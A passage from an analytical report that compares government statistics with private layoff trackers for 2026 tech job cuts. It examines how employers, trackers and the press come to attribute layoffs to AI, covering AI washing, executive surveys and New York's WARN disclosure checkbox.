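| August 2026 | 42,000 | 1.5% | 1,768,000 |
| September 2026 | 46,000 | 1.7% | 1,641,000 |

From June to August, Information employers laid off or discharged 134,000 people. Challenger counted 31,473 tech cuts in those three months, less than a quarter as many, although it covers many tech companies outside Information. The JOLTS figure is higher partly because it includes small employers and people fired one at a time. Film and television companies probably also add a lot to it, since they often hire people for a single production.

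The timing differs too. The Bureau records a layoff when the person leaves, so an employee who gets 60 days' notice in April doesn't count until June. Challenger would count the same job in April.

The numbers for Information are also imprecise because the sector is small and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys only a sample of employers. The Bureau's *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026) lists 20,000 people, or 0.7 percentage points, as the smallest monthly change in the sector that is statistically significant at a 90 percent confidence level. The drop from 54,000 in June to 38,000 in July is smaller than that, so it could be sampling error.

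People can easily read too much into a single month such as March. Layoffs in the information sector rose by 13,000 that month, or 0.5 percentage points, but this increase was also below the threshold in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' test. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a larger increase over the year to March, when the sector's layoff rate rose from 1.3 to 2.4 percent, the most of any sector.

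That 1.1-point rise is well above the 0.7-point threshold. The threshold applies to month-to-month changes, so it is only a rough guide to changes over a year, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole increase. By September the rate was 0.4 points higher than a year before, which is much weaker evidence of a real increase.

Revisions add to the uncertainty. USAFacts gave about 1.67 million layoffs and discharges for July, while the Bureau's table of 3 November gives 1.702 million. The difference of roughly 30,000 is presumably a revision, and it is almost as large as the entire July figure for Information.

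### What payrolls add

Payroll employment is the number of jobs on employers' payrolls. Changes in it reflect both hiring and every kind of departure, so they can't measure layoffs, but they show whether a sector is shrinking.

The information sector had 2.74 million jobs in November 2026, 109,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). Employment in the whole economy grew over nearly the same period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* (2026). The information sector's decline had slowed by the autumn. It lost 7,000 jobs in the last three months and gained 1,000 in November.

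The net loss of 109,000 jobs is close to some of the tracker totals only by chance. Information employers laid off or discharged an average of 45,000 people a month from June to September. At that rate, layoffs and discharges alone would total 540,000 in a year, about five times the net loss. Hiring made up for most of the departures.

The payroll figure can also overstate how much tech work has disappeared. Wolf Street notes that many Information workers moved to workplaces with a different industry code and do similar work there. If a programmer leaves a software publisher for a consulting firm, Information loses a job and professional and business services gains one. Employment in that much larger sector rose by 197,000 over the year, but the total doesn't separate tech jobs from others.

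The longer decline began after the pandemic hiring boom. Careeronaut's *The US Information sector has lost 342,000 jobs since November 2022* (2026) reports that the sector shrank 11 percent, from a peak of 3.115 million jobs to 2.773 million in April 2026. It also adds up Layoffs.fyi's annual totals for 2022 through 2025 to get 645,094, and explains that the payroll loss is smaller because new hires offset layoffs.

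Hiring explains only part of the difference between the two numbers. Lee counts layoffs worldwide, and his list includes carmakers and lenders, which aren't in the Information sector. Careeronaut calls that sector the government's official measure of tech, but US statistics have no official tech sector.

It also reports that only 1.1 percent of workers in the sector quit in March, which it describes as a low for the decade. This helps explain why layoffs have been prominent. A company that wants to shrink can often wait for people to leave, but when few do, that takes longer and the company may turn to layoffs instead.

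### Direction and level

Challenger's total for tech layoffs through October 2026 was 21 percent higher than for the same months of 2025, calculated from the figures in Blumenfeld, but TrueUp's daily average was slightly lower than in 2025.

The official US figures fit Challenger's increase better. The Information sector's layoff rate was higher than a year earlier in both March and September, and the sector lost jobs while the overall economy added them. TrueUp's worldwide count could still be right, because layoffs outside the US may have fallen.

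Both trackers show layoffs slowing after the spring, and the official figures fit that pattern. The layoff rate in the information sector was 2.4 percent in March and between 1.4 and 1.7 percent from July to September. Blumenfeld reports that Challenger called slower summer months typical, so part of the firm's drop in June may have been seasonal. The JOLTS rates are seasonally adjusted, which makes them somewhat better evidence that the slowdown was real.

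The total number of tech layoffs is harder to check against government records. WARN notices miss most layoffs, and 8-K filings leave out private companies. Payroll data show only the net change in jobs. JOLTS counts actual layoffs in the US, but it has no tech category, and its Information sector includes non-tech businesses and leaves out some tech companies.

Even if the Bureau's Information sector matched tech exactly, its data wouldn't be precise enough to choose between Challenger's 171,501 and TrueUp's 196,349. Over ten months, the two totals differ by about 2,500 people a month, an eighth of the smallest monthly change in Information that the Bureau treats as significant. Averaging the ten months would reduce the sampling error, but if the errors in different months are independent, the average would still be uncertain by about 4,500 people a month in either direction, which is more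 than the 2,500 difference.

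## How cuts come to be attributed to AI

An AI-attributed cut is a job cut for which the employer, or in some trackers the press, gave artificial intelligence as a reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 of them at US-based employers from January through November 2026. TradingPlatforms counted 91,215 at tech companies worldwide by early August. Both figures come from announcements and news stories, and neither measures how many people's work AI now does. The trackers also differ in what they accept as attributing a cut to AI.

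### Challenger's AI category

Challenger has recorded AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023. Blumenfeld put the number of cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2026 at 101,743, about 23 percent of the 443,604 cuts in all industries. Through November, the number was 142,393, which was 21 percent of all cuts and 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026).

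Challenger gives each cut only one reason, so if a company blames weak demand, high costs and new AI tools for 2,000 job cuts, the AI total either rises by 2,000 or doesn't change. It is unclear how Challenger's staff choose the reason.

The AI category also overlaps with an older one, "technological update", which covers automation and new software. In the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed about 20,000 cuts to technological updates and only 75 explicitly to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that the broader category included some AI cuts. He said some companies avoid naming AI because they "don't want press on it", HR Dive reported.

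A month later, the number of 2025 job cuts attributed to AI had jumped from 75 to 10,375, while cuts attributed to technological updates stood at 20,219, according to *Stunning new data reveals 140% layoff spike in July* (Lichtenberg, 2025). A few large employers probably began to cite AI as a reason for cuts, since AI can't have become that much better at office work in one month.

The number of job cuts attributed to AI still varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025) attributed 31,039 cuts to AI that month. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives a total of 54,836 for 2025, and July and October together account for three-quarters of it. In 2026 the monthly figure fell to 1,265 in October and rose to 20,992 in November.

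Procter & Gamble may account for most of the November jump in cuts attributed to AI. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports Andy Challenger as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now also citing AI and tying it to long-term plans. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, gives P&G and the insurer Allstate as examples. Challenger's count probably includes about 15,600 jobs at P&G. If they were listed under AI, they make up roughly three-quarters of the month's AI total, leaving about 5,400 at other companies.

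P&G's plan also shows how unclear the category is. The company wants to automate manufacturing and logistics, which may involve conveyor systems and robots as much as AI. In early 2025, Challenger might have called the same plan a technological update.

### The false 73 percent

Challenger counted 101,743 AI-attributed cuts in the first half of 2026, which is 23 percent of the 443,604 cuts it counted across all industries. The AI figure includes cuts at banks, insurers and shops, so dividing it by Challenger's tech total of 139,156, which gives 73 percent, does not produce the share of tech layoffs attributed to AI.

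Headlines make it easy to mistake an economy-wide ranking for one about tech. In June, Tom's Hardware put May's tech layoffs and AI's rank as the most cited reason for job cuts into one headline. *AI Is Now the Leading Reason Employers Cite for Layoffs* (2026), from eWeek, correctly described the same ranking as covering all US job cuts.

The next table shows the results of the faulty division for several periods. July's AI figure is the total through July (112,713) minus the total through June. April's is from CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026).

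| Period in 2026 | AI-attributed cuts, all industries | Tech cuts, all reasons | AI figure divided by tech figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 21,490 | 33,361 | 64% |
| June | 14,029 | 15,503 | 90% |
| July | 10,970 | 9,867 | 111% |
| November | 20,992 | 6,949 | 302% |
| January to June | 101,743 | 139,156 | 73% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 178,450 | 80% |

Tech companies announced only 6,949 cuts for any reason in November, so at least 14,043 of that month's AI-attributed cuts must have been outside tech. Dividing AI-attributed cuts by tech cuts therefore gives more than 100 percent, which can't be a real share.

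The 73 percent is valid only as an upper limit on AI's share of tech cuts through June, which would be that high only if no employer outside tech had named AI. The totals set no lower limit, because other industries had 304,448 cuts, so all 101,743 cuts attributed to AI could have been outside tech. The share is probably large, since Andy Challenger called AI "the dominant force" in tech, but it can't be calculated from the firm's published tables, which list reasons and industries separately.

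### Broader definitions on other lists

Lee counts a layoff as AI-related on Layoffs.fyi if either the company or the press attributed it to AI. He accepts three kinds of link:

- The company is cutting staff to pay for AI investment.
- It is replacing people with AI.
- It is responding to disruption that AI has caused in its market.

The last category can include layoffs at companies that use no AI. For example, a homework-help website might dismiss its tutors because it lost customers to chatbots.

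TradingPlatforms attributes a layoff to AI if AI was "a factor". By early August, it had attributed 91,215 of 163,427 tech layoffs worldwide to AI, or 56 percent, IANS reported. In April, the figure was just over 39,000 of 80,117, or about half. Because AI can be one factor among several, the 91,215 may include cuts that Challenger would list under restructuring or economic conditions.

Skillsyncer's share is higher still. Rentier Digital's *The 2026 AI layoffs nobody frames right* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives Skillsyncer's count through 16 July as 302 layoffs affecting 201,754 workers. Of these, 164 layoffs (54 percent) affecting about 168,770 workers (84 percent) explicitly cited AI, automation or machine learning as a contributing factor.

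The two percentages differ so much because the AI-attributed layoffs were larger, averaging about 1,030 people compared with 240 for the rest. Perhaps big companies do cut more jobs because of AI, but they also publish longer explanations and get more press coverage, so they have more chances to mention it. The blog isn't a careful source, though. It gives January's tech cuts as roughly 108,000, which is Challenger's total for all industries.

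Duarte (2025) regularly updates the *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* on the education site Programs.com, and says it includes layoffs where AI or automation was "directly named as a driver". The entries don't always meet that standard. In the entry for the chip equipment maker ASML, Duarte writes that the company cut 1,700 jobs while AI demand brought it record orders. Duarte quotes the finance chief on making changes from a position of strength, but doesn't quote anyone naming AI as the reason for the cuts.

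Duarte's total for 2026 was 172,871 people at 37 companies in all industries. The total is labelled as ten months of data, but it covers barely nine because the page was last updated on 2 October. Duarte counts multi-year targets in full in the year a company announces them, as Challenger appears to do.

| Tracker | AI-attributed cuts in 2026 | Share of the tracker's total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
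| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 101,743 | 23% | US-based employers, all industries, to 30 June |
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 142,393 | 21% | US-based employers, all industries, to 30 November |
| TradingPlatforms | 91,215 | 56% | Tech companies worldwide, to early August |
| Skillsyncer, via Rentier Digital | about 168,770 | 84% | All sectors, according to the blog, to 16 July |
| Duarte | 172,871 | no wider total | 37 companies, all industries, to about 2 October |

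TradingPlatforms' 56 percent and Challenger's 21 percent measure different things. TradingPlatforms' figure is higher partly because it covers only tech, where companies talk about AI more.

### One layoff under each rule

A company might dismiss 1,000 people to help pay for new data centres, without any software taking over their work. It may announce that purpose, or it may say only that it is simplifying its structure while newspapers link the cuts to the data centres.

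| Who classifies the layoff | The company says the savings will fund data centres | The company says "restructuring", and the press links it to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Probably AI, possibly cost-cutting | Probably restructuring |
| Lee, on Layoffs.fyi | AI | AI |
| TradingPlatforms | AI | Unclear |
| Skillsyncer | Probably AI | Probably not AI |
| Duarte | Probably AI | Unclear |

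Challenger's entry in the middle column is inferred from how Andy Challenger talks about the data. In May he said tech companies were "often citing AI spend and innovation", according to CFO Brew, so the firm seems to count spending on AI as an AI-related reason for layoffs. But it also has a category for cost-cutting, which was the most cited reason in October 2025, and the company in the example is cutting costs.

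If the company does not mention the data centres, the same 1,000 layoffs can add 1,000 to Lee's AI total and none to Challenger's.

UPS may be a real case of this. Challenger listed the company's 30,000 cuts under Contract Loss. Duarte names UPS among the companies with AI-related layoffs of more than 10,000 people since 2024. If Duarte's UPS entry includes those 30,000 cuts, they make up about a sixth of Duarte's 2026 total but are not in Challenger's AI figure.

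### AI washing and the money argument

Critics accuse companies of AI washing, which means attributing layoffs to AI when other reasons explain them better. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to give new technology as the reason.

Investors give companies a motive to attribute layoffs to AI. Stanislava Savisheva, an analyst at TradingPlatforms, argued that investors now see mass layoffs as a sign of discipline if the company presents them as a pivot to AI. The examples were share price rises of 17 percent at Cisco in after-hours trading, roughly 9 percent at ServiceNow over the following week, and 2.3 percent at Monday.com. These figures are weak evidence, because companies often announce layoffs with their quarterly results, and the results may have moved the shares.

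CBS News reports that shares in the sneaker maker Allbirds rose about 600 percent after it announced a move from footwear to AI. The rise had little to do with layoffs, but it shows how much an AI announcement can raise a company's share price.

Companies can also have reasons to hide AI's role, as Andy Challenger suggested in 2025. If naming AI has since gone from embarrassing to profitable, Challenger's count of cuts attributed to AI would rise even if AI replaced no more people than before. This could explain part of the increase from 54,836 in all of 2025 to 142,393 in eleven months of 2026, but how much can't be determined from the published figures.

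Andy Challenger answers skeptics that even where AI isn't replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" going to it. This is a reasonable defense of the AI label, but it changes what the label means. Replacing support staff with a chatbot depends on the chatbot working, whereas a company can lay them off to buy chips even if AI never becomes able to do their jobs.

The small savings at Meta also weaken the money argument. Rentier Digital, which makes a similar case, puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $135 billion. Even if each of the roughly 8,000 people Meta dismissed cost $400,000 a year, the company would save $3.2 billion, or about 2 percent of that spending. The savings may matter more at Oracle, where TD Cowen estimates that cuts could free up $8 billion to $10 billion.

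The blog adds that Meta moved about 7,000 employees into AI roles at the same time. These employees already worked at Meta, so they didn't replace those who left, and these changes alone would still leave it with about 8,000 fewer employees. The blog is therefore mistaken in concluding that Meta's headcount barely changed. But the transfers do fit Andy Challenger's view that companies are shifting their budgets toward AI.

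### What executives report

The survey that skeptics cite most is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). It asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected employment at their own firm over the past three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect.

The survey is well designed for this purpose. In the US and Britain, the organizers recruited executives by phone, confirmed their positions and didn't pay them, which keeps out impostors. Respondents chose among five answers, from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent. To calculate averages, the researchers counted a change of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent and a smaller one as 2.5 percent.

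| Country | Firms reporting no effect on employment, past three years | Average effect, past three years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | −0.14% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% |

News stories sometimes give the result as "over 80 percent" instead of 90 percent. Yotzov and colleagues used the lower figure in their paper's February abstract and changed it in the March revision.

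The paper doesn't match its respondents to layoff announcements, so it can't show whether the executives who report no effect work at the companies that blame AI in public. Rentier Digital assumes they do when it describes a contradiction between the executives' answers and "those same companies" blaming AI. Most firms in a broad sample are also much smaller than Amazon or Oracle, so a few giants can announce most of the cuts while nine in ten firms see no effect.

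An average close to zero can still mean many jobs. The US has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, and 0.09 percent of that is about 120,000. Challenger attributed 71,825 cuts to AI from 2023 through 2025. The comparison is rough because the survey's answers are coarse and measure AI's net effect on employment, including any jobs it added. But the survey doesn't rule out AI-attributed layoffs on the scale Challenger reported.

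The survey also came too early to test the 2026 figures. The researchers collected answers between November 2025 and January 2026, and two-thirds of all cuts Challenger has attributed to AI came in 2026.

The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, reducing employment at their firms by 0.7 percent on average and by 1.2 percent in the US. About 63 percent still expected no effect. Some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce also said how. They thought around two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which layoff counts don't include.

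Another NBER paper helps explain why a few large companies could dominate the AI totals. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found little evidence that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. But larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected modest gains. They also found routine clerical jobs declining and relative demand for skilled technical jobs rising.

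### Looking for AI in labor data

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, rejects the idea that AI is replacing workers "en masse". "We are not seeing that in the labor data," she said in a statement to Human Resources Director. This doesn't rule out smaller effects at particular companies or in particular jobs. Even 142,393 cuts would be hard to see in a country where employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people a month.

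Ed Yardeni, president of Yardeni Research, sees some evidence of AI job losses in official data. According to CBS News, he pointed to layoffs in professional and business services, which were 150,000 higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. The sector includes many kinds of work, so the total doesn't show whether the extra layoffs were in jobs that AI can do.

Studies of particular groups of workers are more useful here. Yotzov and colleagues cite two. In a 2025 study, Brynjolfsson and others used US payroll records to estimate that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by 16 percent in the occupations most exposed to it, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024.

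If the payroll study is right, AI may reduce employment without many layoffs, for instance because companies stop hiring beginners. Challenger's AI total would then leave out much of the effect, even while it includes layoffs that had little to do with AI.

### Checking stated reasons against what companies do

A company's actions after a layoff can make its stated reason more or less believable. The fintech company Klarna slowed its AI-driven job cuts in 2025 after deciding that they had gone too far, HR Dive reported, citing Bloomberg. This suggests that Klarna had tried to replace people with AI and wasn't only talking about it for the benefit of investors. Klarna is only one company, though, and the executive surveys don't track what companies do after individual layoffs.

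New York State offers a broader check, because employers there have to explain layoffs to the government as well as to the public. In March 2025, the state's Department of Labor added a checkbox to its WARN notice form for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over roughly the next year, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

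HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reported in February that the companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. National Law Review gave the same figure, "more than 160", in May, so it may have repeated an older count, and the record may cover slightly less than a year.

Duarte counts Amazon's 30,000 cuts from October and January as AI-related because Beth Galetti, a senior vice president, had said that advances in AI were one reason the company could manage with fewer people. But Amazon didn't tick the box in New York. Either AI played no part in the job cuts there, or the company explained its layoffs differently to the state than to the public.

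If the companies answered accurately, no ticks out of 160 is strong evidence that AI and automation rarely contributed to layoffs at such companies. If they had contributed at just 2 percent of them, the chance of seeing no ticks would be about 4 percent. But this is a count of companies, not jobs, so it doesn't conflict with a national total that depends on a few very large employers.

There are also good reasons not to take the checkbox at face value. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call it mandatory, but National Law Review points out that the state changed the form without changing the law, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether to tick the box when AI was only one of several causes. A company that dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres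 could honestly leave it blank, because no technology took over their work.

The form also misses smaller layoffs. According to Gutstein and Uddin, a mass layoff in New York generally requires notice if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the staff at the site. An employer that replaces ten people at a time with software would usually stay below both limits.

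State legislators have proposed making disclosure mandatory. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), which Senator Cooney introduced in January, would require employers to disclose in WARN notices whether AI or automation was a factor. Another proposal, which National Law Review described in May, would require employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give notice before a "technological displacement". Willful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day.

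The displacement bill has a narrower definition than any of the trackers. It covers job losses caused wholly or in substantial part by the introduction or expanded use of AI or other automated technology. That would clearly include support staff replaced by a chatbot but probably not support staff dismissed to pay for data centres, although Lee would count both as AI layoffs.
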